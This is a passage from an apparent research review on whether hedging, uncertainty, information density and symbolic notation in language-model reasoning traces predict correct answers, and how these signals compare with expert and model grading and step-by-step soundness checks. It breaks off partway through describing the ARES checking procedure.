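If a model had a 10 percent error rate, a user who rejected every hedged answer would reject four right answers for every wrong one. If the error rate were 80 percent, nine in ten of the rejected answers would be wrong, but accepting the unhedged answers would still be a mistake. In both cases, the model's accuracy on similar questions is a better guide to whether an answer is right than the hedge is.

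The table's figures depend on the hedge rates staying the same as the error rate changes, but a more accurate model might hedge more selectively or not at all. For the same reason, the factor of six for hedge-free traces in the *SELFDOUBT* data may not carry over to harder questions. Even if it did, on a test with 9 percent accuracy it would raise the chance of a right answer only to about 37 percent, compared with 96 percent in the original results.

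### Why good reasoning contains hedges

Suppose a model has to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, and writes:

"The remainder might be 2, because 7 leaves 2. Wait, the remainders of the powers go 2, 4, 3, 1 and repeat, and 100 is a multiple of 4, so it is 1. Perhaps I should check a small case: 7⁴ is 2401, which leaves 1."

The answer is right. The first hedge introduces a guess, "wait" introduces the correction, and "perhaps" introduces a useful check. Two of the three sentences (67 percent) contain a hedge, compared with a median of about 10 percent for Omni-MATH traces. A solution that read "7 leaves 2, so the remainder is 2" would contain no hedges and be wrong.

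The hedge-to-verify ratio is meant for cases like this, but it only partly succeeds. A solution with two hedges ("might" and "perhaps") and one check has a ratio of 2/(1 + 1), or 1. The wrong solution has a ratio of zero, so it still ranks as safer.

*Oops, Wait* distinguishes two uses of "wait" by when they occur. The researchers cut traces short at many points and measured the probability of the correct answer at each. This probability often jumped. Before the jump, "wait" usually came with an attempt to revise the approach. After it, the model was mostly rechecking an answer it had already found, with phrases such as "let me double-check". The second use is a sign of care, but a simple count of "wait" doesn't separate it from the first. This method requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used on new problems.

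Some hedges also describe a real limit. "This step may fail when x = 0" is a necessary warning if the step divides by x, and any honest answer to an incomplete question has to be conditional. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, the share of right answers with a hedge doubled from 8.2 to 16.4 percent when the question lacked crucial information. These hedges were justified because the model had to guess what the question was about, but they make hedging a worse predictor of errors because the guesses happened to be correct. A low AUROC can therefore mean that models fail to hedge when they should, hedge appropriately on answers that turn out to be right, or both.

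### How word lists misread text

Researchers don't agree on which words are hedges. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues include "should", "would", "rather", "often" and "almost", but not "maybe", "I think", "guess" or "stuck", even though "guess" and "stuck" were among the words most strongly associated with wrong answers in their own analysis. They also count "likely" and "generally" as hedges, while Sadi and colleagues put answers with these words in the middle category, together with plain statements. Hedge rates from different papers are therefore not comparable.

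Counting words from a list also ignores how they are used. "A total of 7 is six times as likely as a total of 2, so we would expect 60 rather than 10" expresses no doubt, but it contains three expressions from the list of Vanhoyweghen and colleagues. "Likely" is part of the subject matter, and "would" introduces a consequence. Probability problems will tend to have high hedging rates for this reason alone. A sentence can also express serious doubt without using any word on the list, as in "I can't see why this step works."

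An example from Ahtisham and colleagues seems to illustrate the problem unintentionally. One model explained a wrong label by writing that the teacher had reworded a student's question to highlight that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. The phrase "might not be" describes the student's idea about the measurement, though the paper presents it as a sign that the model was uncertain. The model expressed no doubt about its label, and a correct label could have had the same explanation.

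Lists of checking words have similar faults. "Prove" is one of the ten typical verify words in *SELFDOUBT*. If it enters a model's list, a trace that begins "We have to prove that" gets credit for a check before any reasoning. The ratio also doesn't connect checks to doubts. A model could check an easy addition three times and leave its only questionable assumption unchecked, and the checks would still lower the ratio.

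The results depend on how the word lists are built. When Pandey and colleagues made the criteria for their lists stricter or looser by up to half, the average AUROC of the ratio varied by 12.6 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only the general starting words instead of a list tailored to the model lowered the AUROC by 13 points on one benchmark.

Human judgment avoids some of these errors, but people also disagree. The two raters in *Wrong with Confidence* at first agreed only moderately about which answers were hedged, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. After rereading the definitions and coding the answers again, they agreed perfectly. This shows that people can apply a rule consistently once they settle on one, but a different rule could have given different hedge rates.

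### Do hedges report the model's own confidence?

A hedge could accurately report a model's confidence and still be a poor guide to errors, if that confidence is misplaced. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges reflect confidence in 13 models on 11 datasets. They didn't assume that words have their usual meanings, since "perhaps" would still be informative if a model consistently used it when it was 90 percent confident.

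They measured confidence by repeated sampling. For each sentence in an answer, a program generates several more answers to the same question, and another model judges whether each contradicts the sentence. The confidence is the share of answers that don't. The value of a hedge is then the average confidence of the sentences that contain it:

value of a hedge = (1/S) Σ confidence(s), summed over the S sentences s that contain the hedge.

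Suppose "I think" occurs in four sentences. Of ten additional answers, one contradicts the first sentence, two contradict the second, four the third and five the fourth. The sentences then have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the value of "I think" is their average, 0.70.

These values were fairly stable within a dataset. When the researchers used them to predict the confidence of new sentences from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets it was between 0.12 and 0.29. "I think" may therefore express different levels of confidence in trivia and in science.

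The values of different hedges were also close together. Liu and Cohan measure their spread by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If "perhaps" had a value of 0.60, "I think" 0.70, "probably" 0.75 and a sentence with no hedge 0.85, the coefficient would be 0.12. For the 13 models, it was between 0.08 and 0.29, and larger models usually had lower coefficients. The models' confidence in individual sentences covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, but their choice of words mostly didn't reflect these differences.

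Whether a model hedges at all seems to be more informative than which hedge it chooses. When the order of the hedges included "no hedge" as an option, its rank correlation between datasets was 0.68 or higher for most models. Without that option, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B. Scoring "possibly" as more doubtful than "probably" would therefore have little basis in how most of these models use the words.

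Hedges probably had a better chance of marking wrong answers in this experiment than in ordinary use, because the prompt told the models to hedge when they were uncertain. The experiment also used concise answers, and Liu and Cohan leave complex reasoning to future work. Like other sampling methods, their measure assigns high confidence to mistakes that a model makes consistently.

Sampling agreement also differs from token probability. Comparing hedges with token probabilities requires looking at the tokens of the claim itself. In "the answer is probably 12", the relevant probability is that of "12". The probability of "probably" measures only how predictable that word was, and a model that often hedges could give it 0.99. The high entropy of words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" doesn't establish uncertainty about the claim either, because it may reflect a choice of wording.

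Sadi and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because the service they used returned no log-probabilities. They cite earlier research that found only moderate agreement between the uncertainty that models express in words and their internal uncertainty. The *SELFDOUBT* results also suggest that a model's different expressions of doubt are partly independent. On the GPQA science questions, the hedge-to-verify ratio predicted errors better than stated confidence did for Qwen3 4B (AUROC 0.81 against 0.63), but worse for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.69 against 0.81).

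Hedging that perfectly matched token probabilities wouldn't always be desirable. If someone had asked the models that always answered "heads" to predict a real coin flip, "it could be heads" would have been a better answer than "it will be heads", even though the hedge would not have matched the token's probability.

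## Does dense or symbolic text mark sound reasoning?

Neither density nor symbols reliably mark sound reasoning. When a model answers the same question several times, the evenness of density across a trace is somewhat related to whether the final answer is right, but trace length may explain much of this. Symbols mainly reflect what kind of problem the model is solving. They also make a wrong step easier to catch, but that doesn't make a symbolic step more likely to be right. Only one experiment in this section has labels for individual steps, and none tests whether dense or symbolic derivations are more rigorous.

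### Measuring density and its variation

The usual density of a step is the mean surprisal (negative log-probability) of its tokens, but some researchers use the mean entropy instead. To measure how much density varies within a solution, they rescale the steps and take the variance:

d′ᵢ = (dᵢ − lowest d) / (highest d − lowest d)

variance = (1/n) Σ (d′ᵢ − m)², where dᵢ is the density of step i, n is the number of steps and m is the mean of the rescaled values.

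Rescaling sets the least dense step of every solution to 0 and the densest to 1, so the variance reflects how the steps are spread between those extremes but not how far apart the extremes were originally. A solution whose steps range from 0.10 to 0.11 nats can have the same variance as one whose steps range from 0.1 to 2.0 nats.

The variance also depends on the number of steps. A solution with two steps always has a variance of 0.25, the maximum, because its rescaled values are 0 and 1. With n steps, the variance is at least 1/(2n), which is 0.17 for three steps and 0.05 for ten. Short solutions therefore tend to have high variance regardless of their content.

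Other measures, such as the share of removable tokens and symbol density, don't use the model's probabilities. In "The area is 7 × 4 = 28", the program Kalhan and colleagues use would remove "the" and "is", two of eight tokens, so the removable share is 0.25. The symbol density is also 0.25 if only "×" and "=" count as symbols, but 0.63 if numerals count too.

Compression is another option, since a program can shorten repetitive text more than varied text. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Density Inference for Efficient Language Model Reasoning*, define density as

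density = 1 − (compressed length / original length)

and treat high values as dense. As printed, this formula does the opposite. A repetitive passage that shrinks from 100 tokens to 20 scores 0.80, while one that only shrinks to 95 scores 0.05. They report a density of 0.81 for calculations and 0.19 for the explanations around them, and a correlation of 0.85 with expert ratings. They may have computed something other than the formula they printed.

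### Evenness between steps and over the whole trace

The uniform information density hypothesis rests on the idea that sudden peaks are hard for a listener to process. A common version models the listener's effort as

effort ∝ Σ s(u)ᵏ + c·N, where s(u) is the surprisal of unit u, N is the number of units, c is a positive constant and k is greater than 1.

Suppose four words carry 8 bits in total, and we raise each word's bits to the power k and add the results. With k = 2, the sum is 16 if each word carries 2 bits, but 28 if three carry 1 bit and the last carries 5. With k = 1, both sums are 8, so how evenly the bits are spread makes no difference.

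Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) tested whether good reasoning traces are also even, in two papers with the same title, *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*. "Even" can mean two things here. Consider two traces with these rescaled densities:

- 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0
- 1.0, 0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4

Both traces contain the same six values, so both have a variance of 0.12. But neighbouring steps differ by 0.2 in the falling trace and by an average of 0.6 in the other. Variance ignores the order of the steps, so it measures evenness over the whole trace but not between neighbouring steps.

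Gwak and colleagues count jumps between neighbouring steps. A jump is a change in density, up or down, that is more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change. In the longer paper, each model wrote five traces per question, and a program chose the trace with the fewest or most jumps, or the highest or lowest variance. The table shows how often the chosen trace had the right final answer on three mathematics competitions.

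| Trace chosen | Distilled DeepSeek 7B: AIME | DeepSeek: BRUMO | DeepSeek: HMMT | Qwen3 8B: AIME | Qwen3: BRUMO | Qwen3: HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all traces | 40% | 54% | 24% | 67% | 68% | 43% |
| Fewest jumps | 53% | 56% | 30% | 69% | 70% | 48% |
| Most jumps | 27% | 39% | 18% | 63% | 63% | 40% |
| Highest variance | 52% | 64% | 26% | 70% | 61% | 47% |
| Lowest variance | 33% | 44% | 16% | 66% | 68% | 41% |
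| Highest self-certainty | 48% | 52% | 28% | 63% | 71% | 50% |

Traces with few jumps did better than traces with many in every column, and traces with high variance did better than those with low variance in five of the six. So the better traces varied little from step to step but widely overall, and only the small variation between steps fits the hypothesis about human speech. On average, entropy in the correct AIME traces fluctuated at first and then fell smoothly towards zero. A smooth fall produces few jumps and a high variance, like the falling trace in the example. Entropy in the wrong traces stayed roughly flat, with occasional spikes.

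Every comparison is between traces for the same question, so difficulty can't explain the differences, an advantage over most experiments on token-level uncertainty. However, each competition has only 30 questions. Gwak and colleagues also overstate the result for Qwen3. They report that choosing traces by evenness consistently beats other methods, but self-certainty did slightly better than either of their measures on BRUMO and HMMT.

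The shorter paper used only Qwen3-8B and emphasises unevenness. On AIME, the highest-variance traces were right 72.2 percent of the time and the lowest-variance ones 64.4 percent. Self-certainty reached 68.9 percent, so the improvement over it was 3.3 points. The paper gives this improvement as 4.9 points, which is the gain over average accuracy. Evenness between neighbours had mixed effects. These results are not an independent replication, because they come from the same researchers and one of the same models.

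### Could trace length explain the pattern?

Both measures depend on trace length. A trace with more steps has more chances to contain a jump, and its rescaled variance tends to be lower because its extremes are further apart. If step densities were random draws from a normal distribution, a trace of 200 steps would have well over ten times as many jumps as a trace of 20, and its rescaled variance would be about 0.03 instead of 0.07. Choosing the trace with the fewest jumps or the highest variance therefore tends to select a short one, and short traces are more often correct in mathematics.

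Gwak and colleagues compare their measures with self-certainty, confidence and entropy, but not with length. They mention individual wrong traces that were shorter than right ones, which shows only that length is an imperfect guide to correctness. Choosing the shortest of the five traces would have been a simple check.

Another weakness of the jump count is that its threshold depends on the trace's own changes in density. If density alternated between 0 and 1 at every step, the standard deviation of the changes would be about 1, and no change would exceed the threshold. The program would therefore treat the trace as perfectly even between neighbouring steps.

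The results also depend on how traces are split into steps. The main experiment splits them at blank lines. Gwak and colleagues repeated it with fixed windows of 2,048 tokens, and with steps that begin at words such as "But" and "Wait". The table shows how often each kind of trace did better than its opposite.

| Division into steps | Few jumps better than many | High variance better than low |
|---|---|---|
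| Blank lines | 7 of 8, 1 tie | 6 of 8 |
| Windows of 2,048 tokens | 0 of 9, 9 ties | 8 of 9 |
| Words such as "But" and "Wait" | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9, 2 ties |

The nine ties mean that the jump count didn't distinguish the traces at all, though the longer paper describes the pattern as robust. The reason is probably that short traces could not contain a jump. A value can lie more than three standard deviations from its group's mean only if the group has at least 11 members, and 11 changes require 12 windows, or more than 22,500 tokens. The advantage of high variance nearly disappears when steps are defined by words.

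Gwak and colleagues suggest that reasoning traces are uneven overall because the model isn't writing for a listener. They tested this by telling the models to explain their reasoning to someone, which should have lowered the overall variance. Instead, it rose by 6 percent for Qwen3 and 11 percent for the distilled DeepSeek model, while unevenness between neighbouring parts of the trace fell by 29 and 18 percent, respectively. Higher overall variance and lower unevenness between neighbours went with right answers in the main experiment, but here accuracy on AIME fell by four points for each model, so producing the pattern was not enough to improve the answers.

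### A reversal that the numbers don't support

In *The Density of Thought*, Kalhan and colleagues report that the relation between evenness and correctness depends on how a model was trained. Even solutions are supposedly better in ordinary fine-tuned models, and uneven ones in models distilled from a reasoning model. Their evidence is one solution to each of 60 GSM8K problems from each of six models. For each model they compute

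gap = mean variance of correct solutions − mean variance of wrong solutions

A positive gap means that the correct solutions were more uneven.

| Model | Correct, of 60 | Gap | Correct solutions, by the definition | Correct solutions, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16 | −0.029 | more even | "reversed" |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31 | +0.020 | more uneven | more even |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | −0.003 | about the same | about the same |
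| Qwen2.5 7B | 38 | −0.001 | about the same | about the same |
| Distilled DeepSeek 1.5B | 40 | +0.013 | more uneven | more uneven |
| Distilled DeepSeek 7B | 46 | +0.014 | more uneven | more uneven |

The two models with 1.5 billion parameters both have positive gaps, so the table shows no reversal between them, but the paper describes them in opposite ways. A misprint in the definition of the gap wouldn't explain the discrepancy. If the gap were wrong minus correct, the correct solutions would be more even in both models.

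The gaps are also small and based on few solutions. The larger distilled model got only 14 problems wrong. Another table in the paper lists the ordinary 1.5B model's gap as +0.002 instead of +0.020, with the same accuracy and number of problems, and marks it as not statistically significant. Grade-school problems often need only a few steps, and a three-step solution can't have a variance below 0.17, so a small difference in length between right and wrong solutions could produce gaps of this size.

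Kalhan and colleagues present the removable-word share as independent confirmation and write that it agrees in sign with the variance under four conditions. In their table, the signs agree in only one of the four. Even full agreement would be hard to interpret, because the share measures how terse a text is, while the variance measures how its density changes from step to step.

### Making a model write more densely

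Kalhan and colleagues also tried to control density while the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was solving the 60 problems. Its accuracy was normally 60.0 percent, but fell to 50.0 percent, or six fewer problems, when it was prompted to use compact, symbolic notation. In a more direct test, a program measured the variance as the model wrote and inserted a corrective phrase whenever the variance moved away from the target. Accuracy fell to 8.3 percent, or five of the 60 problems.

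They conclude that density patterns are "functionally load-bearing", meaning that the model needs them to reason. But inserting any text mid-step could disrupt a solution. The collapse occurred with several wordings of the corrective phrase, but the paper reports no test with a neutral phrase inserted at the same points. There was also little reason to expect a benefit, because right and wrong solutions had almost the same variance in this model.

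Gentler methods raised accuracy in the 1.5B model. Each used a "steering vector", the difference between the model's internal state when asked to reason step by step and when asked to answer directly. Adding the vector before generation, along with a hint about the problem's structure, raised the number of correct answers from 31 to 39. Another method added the vector when a token's entropy was well above average and subtracted a little of it when entropy was well below average. It gave between 33 and 37 correct answers at the five strengths tested.

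These gains are modest for 60 problems, and the researchers set the entropy thresholds on the same problems they used for evaluation. More importantly, Kalhan and colleagues acknowledge that the vector represents a general tendency to reason in steps, so an improvement from adding it doesn't show that density was the cause.

Shorter, more symbolic text can go with better or worse results depending on how the model produces it. With Qwen3-14B, Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two compressed forms:

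| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 83.6% | 41.2% | – |
| Numbers and symbols only | 81.9% | 36.8% | −66% |
| Denser | 88.2% | 47.9% | −59% |

The proposed method, Denser, chooses a notation to suit the problem, reasons in it, and then expands the result into a readable answer. Its output before the expansion is also heavily symbolic, so the share of symbols can't explain why Denser gained accuracy while the other compressed form lost it. Both results measure only the accuracy of final answers.

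Text can also be terse because steps are missing. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, deleted steps from the middle of sound mathematical solutions and asked language models to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70 percent of the middle steps gone, o4-mini gave an average rating of 2.9. GPT-4.1, which could see the original solution and the deleted steps, gave 2.2. A derivation with large gaps can therefore still look fairly complete, so compactness alone does not show rigour.

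### What an equals sign marks

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked which tasks benefit when a model writes out its steps instead of answering at once. They reviewed 110 papers and ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. In the papers they reviewed, writing out steps raised average performance from 45.5 to 56.9 on symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks, but only from 56.1 to 56.8 on all other tasks.

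On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, up to 95 percent of the gain from writing out steps came from items with an equals sign in the question or in the model's output. This result shows where writing out steps helps, but not whether the steps are right. Suppose it raises accuracy from 40 to 70 percent on items with an equals sign, and from 80 to 81 percent on the others. The items with an equals sign would then account for nearly all of the gain, although their solutions would be wrong more often than those for the other items.

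Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Most of the benefit came from doing calculations and tracking intermediate results. Models did better still when they wrote only the plan, as a program or a set of logical formulas, and passed it to an external solver. The equals sign thus seems to mark problems where a record of intermediate values is useful. These experiments are from 2024 and used models prompted to reason in steps, so the size of the effect may be different for current reasoning models.

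### Symbols and checking

Another part of *C2-Faith* provides the evidence about individual steps. Mittal and Arike started with 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the previous steps. A judge was then shown the previous steps and the altered one, and decided whether the altered step followed.

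The judge o4-mini caught 92.0 percent of the altered steps. Symbol density averaged 0.235 in the steps it caught and 0.139 in those it missed, the largest difference among the features that Mittal and Arike compared. The average number of words was nearly the same in both groups (11.9 and 11.8).

The obvious explanation is that symbols give the judge something definite to compare. If the previous steps require adding 19x to both sides and the altered step subtracts it, the conflict is easy to see. Words such as "let", "cancel" and "just need" were more common in the altered steps that the judge wrongly accepted, while fractions and square roots were more common in those it caught. The judge caught 93 percent of altered numbers and 95 percent of altered operators, but only 81 percent of changes that substantially reworded the step.

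But every step in this comparison was wrong, so the result can't show that symbolic steps are more often right, only that their errors may be easier to see. Even that is somewhat uncertain, because the average for missed steps is based on only about 36 cases. The judge also rejected 10.4 percent of the original, correct steps. If it was more likely to reject symbolic steps, whether right or wrong, the same difference in density would appear.

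Symbols don't make checking automatic either. One of the alterations changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true but is the wrong equation for that point in the solution. A program that checked only whether each equation was true would accept it.

### Symbolic and numerical solutions in physics

People solving physics problems can often choose how much algebra to write. *Symbolic or Numerical?* (Dan, Cai and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a 14 kg crate that slows from 0.60 to 0.20 m/s while someone pushes it 0.50 m with a force of 40 N. The problem is to find how much thermal energy friction produces.

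A numerical solution calculates each quantity as it goes. The push does 40 × 0.50 = 20 J of work, the crate's kinetic energy changes by −2.2 J, and the thermal energy is therefore 20 + 2.2, or about 22 J. A symbolic solution derives a formula before using any numbers:

ΔE = F·d − ½ m (v² − v₀²)

It then puts in the values and also gets 22 J. The two solutions are equally valid, but the symbolic one is easier to check because readers can test its formula on simpler cases. For example, if the speed doesn't change, the formula correctly implies that all of the work becomes thermal energy.

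Dan and colleagues had a language model classify solutions to textbook physics problems by approach. DeepSeek-R1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from it tended to use symbolic derivation in their correct solutions. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, mostly substituted numbers in both correct and incorrect solutions. Since R1 was more accurate than V3, Dan and colleagues describe symbolic reasoning as a driver of good performance.

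A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 doesn't fit this account. It used numerical substitution in 73.6 percent of its correct solutions and 57.6 percent of its wrong ones, so substitution was the better sign of a correct answer. It was also more accurate than the Llama model, which used more symbolic derivation, by 72.4 to 62.8 percent, or 63.9 to 59.6 percent when the prompt included worked examples. The preference for symbols is a difference between models that also differ in size and training, so it doesn't show that a given model is more likely to be right when it writes more algebra.

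All these figures concern final answers, which counted as correct if they were within 5 percent of the reference value. Testing the approach itself would require having the same model solve the same problems both ways and labeling each step.

### Mathematical words and the subject of the question

A word can predict accuracy simply because it belongs to a subject the model is better at. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that "equation", "substitute", "formula", "compute" and similar words were among those associated with the highest average accuracy. They attribute this to the models' better results on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

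Suppose a model answers 200 mathematics questions and 200 history questions, and within each subject, answers containing the word "equation" are correct as often as answers without it.

| Subject | With "equation": right / total | Without it: right / total | Accuracy in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 / 160 | 20 / 40 | 50% |
| History | 4 / 20 | 36 / 180 | 20% |
| Combined | 84 / 180 | 56 / 220 | 47% with, 25% without |

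In the combined data, traces containing the word "equation" are correct nearly twice as often as traces without it. But among mathematics solutions, accuracy is 50 percent with or without the word, so it doesn't help predict whether a particular solution is correct.

Differences in subject matter may not explain the whole pattern that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found. Claude's accuracy was 10 percent on the mathematics questions and 9.2 percent on the entire exam, and DeepSeek-R1's was 9.1 and 8.6 percent. If a word only indicated that a question was about mathematics, Claude's accuracy on answers containing it could therefore be 10 percent at most. The other benchmark, Omni-MATH, contains only mathematics, so differences between mathematics and other subjects can't explain the pattern there, although differences between branches of mathematics could. Comparing solutions to the same question,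 as Gwak and colleagues did for density, would remove both kinds of difference.

Subject matter also confounds symbol density, which will be high in algebra and low in history whatever the quality of the reasoning. A classifier trained on mixed subjects could score well by recognising mathematics, without learning to detect errors.

### Wrong equations and valid prose

An example from Zhao and colleagues shows how a derivation full of equations can fail. The problem is to find the integral of x³(1 − x)⁴ from 0 to 1. The model correctly expands the product, integrates each term and reaches

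1/4 − 4/5 + 1 − 4/7 + 1/8

It then gives the terms a common denominator of 280, but writes the numerator of 1/4 as 280 instead of 70. Its final answer is 1/120 instead of 1/280. Nearly all of the solution is symbolic and most of its steps are valid, but neither fact helps with the invalid step.

The Denser solution to the same problem is even more symbolic and reaches the right answer, but a strict reader would reject one step. It puts the terms over 120, rounds one numerator to 68.57, and arrives at 0.43/120, which it equates to 1/280. In fact 0.43/120 is about 1/279, so the exact fraction doesn't follow from the rounded one.

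Symbol density can't distinguish sound solutions from unsound ones when all of them are symbolic. In *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*, Meadows, James and Freitas (2024) had models write physics derivations as equations joined only by the word "and". In one derivation related to the uncertainty principle, GPT-4 left in an integral sign that a substitution should have removed, and got another integral wrong by a factor of 2π.

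That derivation still scored 81 on ROUGE, which measures how much a text overlaps with a reference solution, while GPT-4's derivations averaged 84. A misplaced integral sign is only a small part of a page of algebra, so it barely affects the overlap score. GPT-4 is an old model, but a newer one could make the same kind of error, and the score would be just as insensitive to it.

A valid argument may need almost no symbols. For example, non-overlapping dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white square, and a complete covering would need equal numbers of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This proof is complete, and adding "32 ≠ 30" would raise its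 symbol density without making it more rigorous.

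## How do these signals compare with checking the derivation itself?

Checking a derivation gives more direct evidence about its quality than uncertainty, hedging or notation does, but checks can also be wrong. Experts overlook mistakes, model judges accept many faulty proofs, and a formal proof checker can verify a proof of the wrong statement. Few experiments apply both a signal and a check to the same solutions, so most of the comparison relies on separate studies.

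### Human grading

*The Open Proof Corpus* contains 5,062 proofs that six models from 2025 wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Its 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, gave a reason, and accepted 43 percent. Their standard was close to that of a rigorous derivation, although the guidelines allowed minor omissions.

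Two judges graded about 10 percent of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of them. If each judge makes mistakes independently at a rate p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which gives p ≈ 5 percent. The true rate could be higher, because the judges probably tend to overlook the same subtle errors.

For 112 problems that have a final answer, the judges graded only solutions that reached the correct one. Also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8 percent and o3's by almost 30 percent, to 59.5 percent. Roughly three in ten of o3's correct answers came with a faulty proof, and a signal that perfectly predicted whether final answers were correct would fail to detect any of these faults.

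The models' faulty proofs seldom came with a warning. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of these. The other solutions may still have contained hedges such as "might" or "probably", which are weaker than an admission of failure.

### Model judges

Model judges are cheaper than experts, and the best of them did about as well on this corpus. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3 percent of the time, or 90.8 percent with a majority vote over five attempts. Running it on the whole set cost $118, about 40 cents per proof. GPT-4.1 matched 61.4 percent of the labels, which is worse than rejecting every proof, since 64 percent of them were incorrect.

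Three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than they judged other models' proofs. For example, o3 judged 76.9 percent of its own proofs correctly, compared with at least 84.8 percent of each other model's. This is a reason to use a different model as the judge, and another is that repeated sampling fails to reveal systematic mistakes.

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) found model judges much less reliable on university mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten subjects, and 48 experts scored the proofs from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows small flaws in presentation but no real gap. The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. Seven model judges then scored them too.

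| Judge | Proofs passed | Faulty proofs passed | Sound proofs rejected | Sound share of passed proofs | AUROC of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 83% | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 82% | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 73% | 0.61 |

The approximate figures and the AUROCs are calculated from the published rates. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is the closest to the experts', but partly because its two kinds of error offset each other. It passed two in five faulty proofs and rejected one in eight sound ones. Approval from Llama 4 Maverick raises the chance that a proof is sound only from 68 to 73 percent.

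The judges' AUROC of 0.77 is no higher than many of those for token-level uncertainty in earlier sections, but the judges had to find gaps in proofs that often looked complete, while token-level uncertainty was used to predict whether final answers were correct. Pass-or-fail verdicts also discard information, so ranking proofs by the judge's full score would probably give a somewhat higher AUROC.

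The difference between the two studies may come from the material, since about 84 percent of the problems in *The Open Proof Corpus* are at high-school level. Leniency also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were harsher than the experts by about 0.15, perhaps because they penalised standard steps that a specialist would accept without explanation.

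Gonzalez and colleagues report a weak positive correlation, of about 0.16, between the density of LaTeX, the markup for mathematical formulas, and the scores given by Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max. They found no such link for GPT-5.2 Pro. Symbols helped a judge catch altered steps in the *C2-Faith* experiment, but here they seem to have made some judges more generous.

### Noticing what is missing

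Most people who read a model's reasoning are not experts and are not paid to grade it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether 800 online participants noticed errors in step-by-step explanations. The explanations supported moral judgements about situations shown in pictures, so the results may not carry over to proofs. Each participant read one explanation, which was either sound or had one kind of error inserted.

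| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. A reader can see a contradiction in the text but has to infer that a premise is absent. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, and so applied a looser standard rather than overlooking a flaw. Participants who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who had read a sound explanation (3.12 versus 3.23).

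Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. With it, 40.5 percent reported one, compared with 47.0 percent for neutral wording and 50.4 percent for hedged wording. These rates seem to include sound explanations, since they are too low to be averages over flawed ones alone, so part of the decline could be fewer false alarms. Still, a hedge may help readers by prompting them to look more closely, even when it is a weak sign of whether the answer is right.

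Six models had the same weakness, detecting between 30 and 68 percent of the missing steps but 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions. Detection of missing steps rose from 31 percent with a general request to find errors to 79 percent with a prompt that listed the types of error, with false alarms on 20 percent of sound explanations in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90 percent, but it also led to false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

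### Checking each step from verified premises

A judge that reads a whole solution can also be misled by an early error, because later steps may follow correctly from it. DebugML, the group behind a method named ARES, gives an example. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator x, and the fraction equals 2/5. A faulty solution copies 2/5 as 3/5:

- x / (3x − 7) = 3/5
- 5x = 9x − 20
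- x = 5

The first line contradicts the question. The second contains an arithmetic error, since 3 × 7 is 21. The third follows from the second, so it is valid in the sense used so far, but no true statement supports it. ARES is stricter and requires each step to follow from the question and from earlier steps that have passed the check.

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, describe the procedure:

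1. A program starts many parallel samples, each containing the statements given in the question.
2. For the next step, a language model estimates the probability that the step follows from the statements in each sample.
3. The step's score is the average of these probabilities.
4. The program adds the step to each sample with the probability estimated for that sample, then moves on to the following step.

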